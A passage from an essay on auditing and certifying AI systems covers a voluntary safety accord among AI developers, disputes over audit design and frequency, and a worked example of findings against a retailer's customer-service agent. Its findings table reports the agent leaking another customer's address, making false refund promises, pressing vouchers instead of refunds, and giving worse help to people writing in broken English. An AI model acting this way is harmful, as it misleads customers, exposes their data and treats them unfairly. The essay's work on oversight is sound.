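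At the federal level, there is only a voluntary accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. Each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

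The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so auditors who start in December may have none to check against for the first month. They could use the time to explore, which might help the companies write better standards. But they couldn't yet give an opinion on whether the companies meet them.

It is also unclear what sort of work will count. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its agreements with four outside assessors as fulfilling the accord, though none of the four will audit the whole company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from more demand for accredited auditors.

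### Disagreements over design

Some of the disagreement is about how much to leave to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach of California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53. Under that law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims. The report argues that AI changes so fast that detailed rules might entrench bad policies, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. It proposes collecting evidence first and using it to write better rules.

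Exploratory audits suit this approach because they are good at producing evidence about risks that no rules cover. CDT is more worried that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important harms and protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company could point to a successful audit after someone was hurt, even though the audit never covered that kind of injury. The two positions overlap, because the Carnegie report also calls for stronger evaluation and assessment. But CDT's concern is a good reason not to let companies use the word "certified" for an audit whose scope they chose.

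People also disagree about how often to audit. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. Illinois will require an annual audit. Annual audits may be enough for things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release. But if the retailer updates its agent every four weeks, an annual test of its behaviour would cover about one release in thirteen. It would make more sense to repeat the core test for each release and run exploratory tests a few times a year.

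Another question is how many evaluators to use. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently, which makes the results hard to compare. A regulator could respond by requiring a common design. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, instead asks companies to host several organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ. A common design would suit buyers who want to compare products, but a regulator would learn more from teams that explain why they disagree.

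### Which findings could block the retailer's certificate

A finding should be able to block the certificate if someone has verified it, it breaks a rule that existed before the audit, and the certifier had already said that breaking this rule is serious enough. This applies even if only one team found it. For example, if Team B missed a leaked address because it was examining something else, the certifier should not ignore the leak.

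Here is how this would apply to six of the things the teams noticed:

| What the auditors saw | Effect on the certificate | Reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gave a delivery address that wasn't on the tester's account | Pause now; block if the address belongs to another customer | The retailer's records can settle whose address it is |
| The agent says gift-card purchases can't be refunded | Block until the retailer fixes it and the agent passes a new test | The statement contradicts the refund policy |
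| The agent made false refund promises in 9 of 200 requests | Depends on the published rule | Passes if the observed rate must be below 5%; fails if the team must show that the true rate is |
| The agent often doesn't mention that customers can complain | More testing | Team A added this criterion midway; block only if an existing rule requires the agent to mention it |
| The agent keeps offering vouchers instead of refunds | More testing | Two auditors agreed too little about what counts as pressure |
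| The agent gives shorter, discouraging replies to customers who write in broken English | More testing, as a priority | Send the same requests in fluent and broken English and have people compare the help given |

The last three could still be serious. If the agent treats people worse because of their English, that may matter far more than an occasional false promise that staff catch. But the certifier doesn't yet know how often the agent does this, or whether other people would judge the replies the same way.

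The auditors should establish what happened and state how sure they are. They shouldn't decide on the certificate, because people who have spent ten days finding a fault may overrate its importance. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, already requires someone who took no part in the evaluation to make that decision. The retailer should be able to correct factual errors and appeal, but not choose which findings count.

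Some harms will fall outside the standard. The certifier could then suspend its decision for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while the body that wrote the standard decides whether the harm should count. That body should include people who speak for customers, since the retailer and the auditors may both find it convenient to call a harm minor. If the body adds a rule, the rival agent also has to pass the new test.
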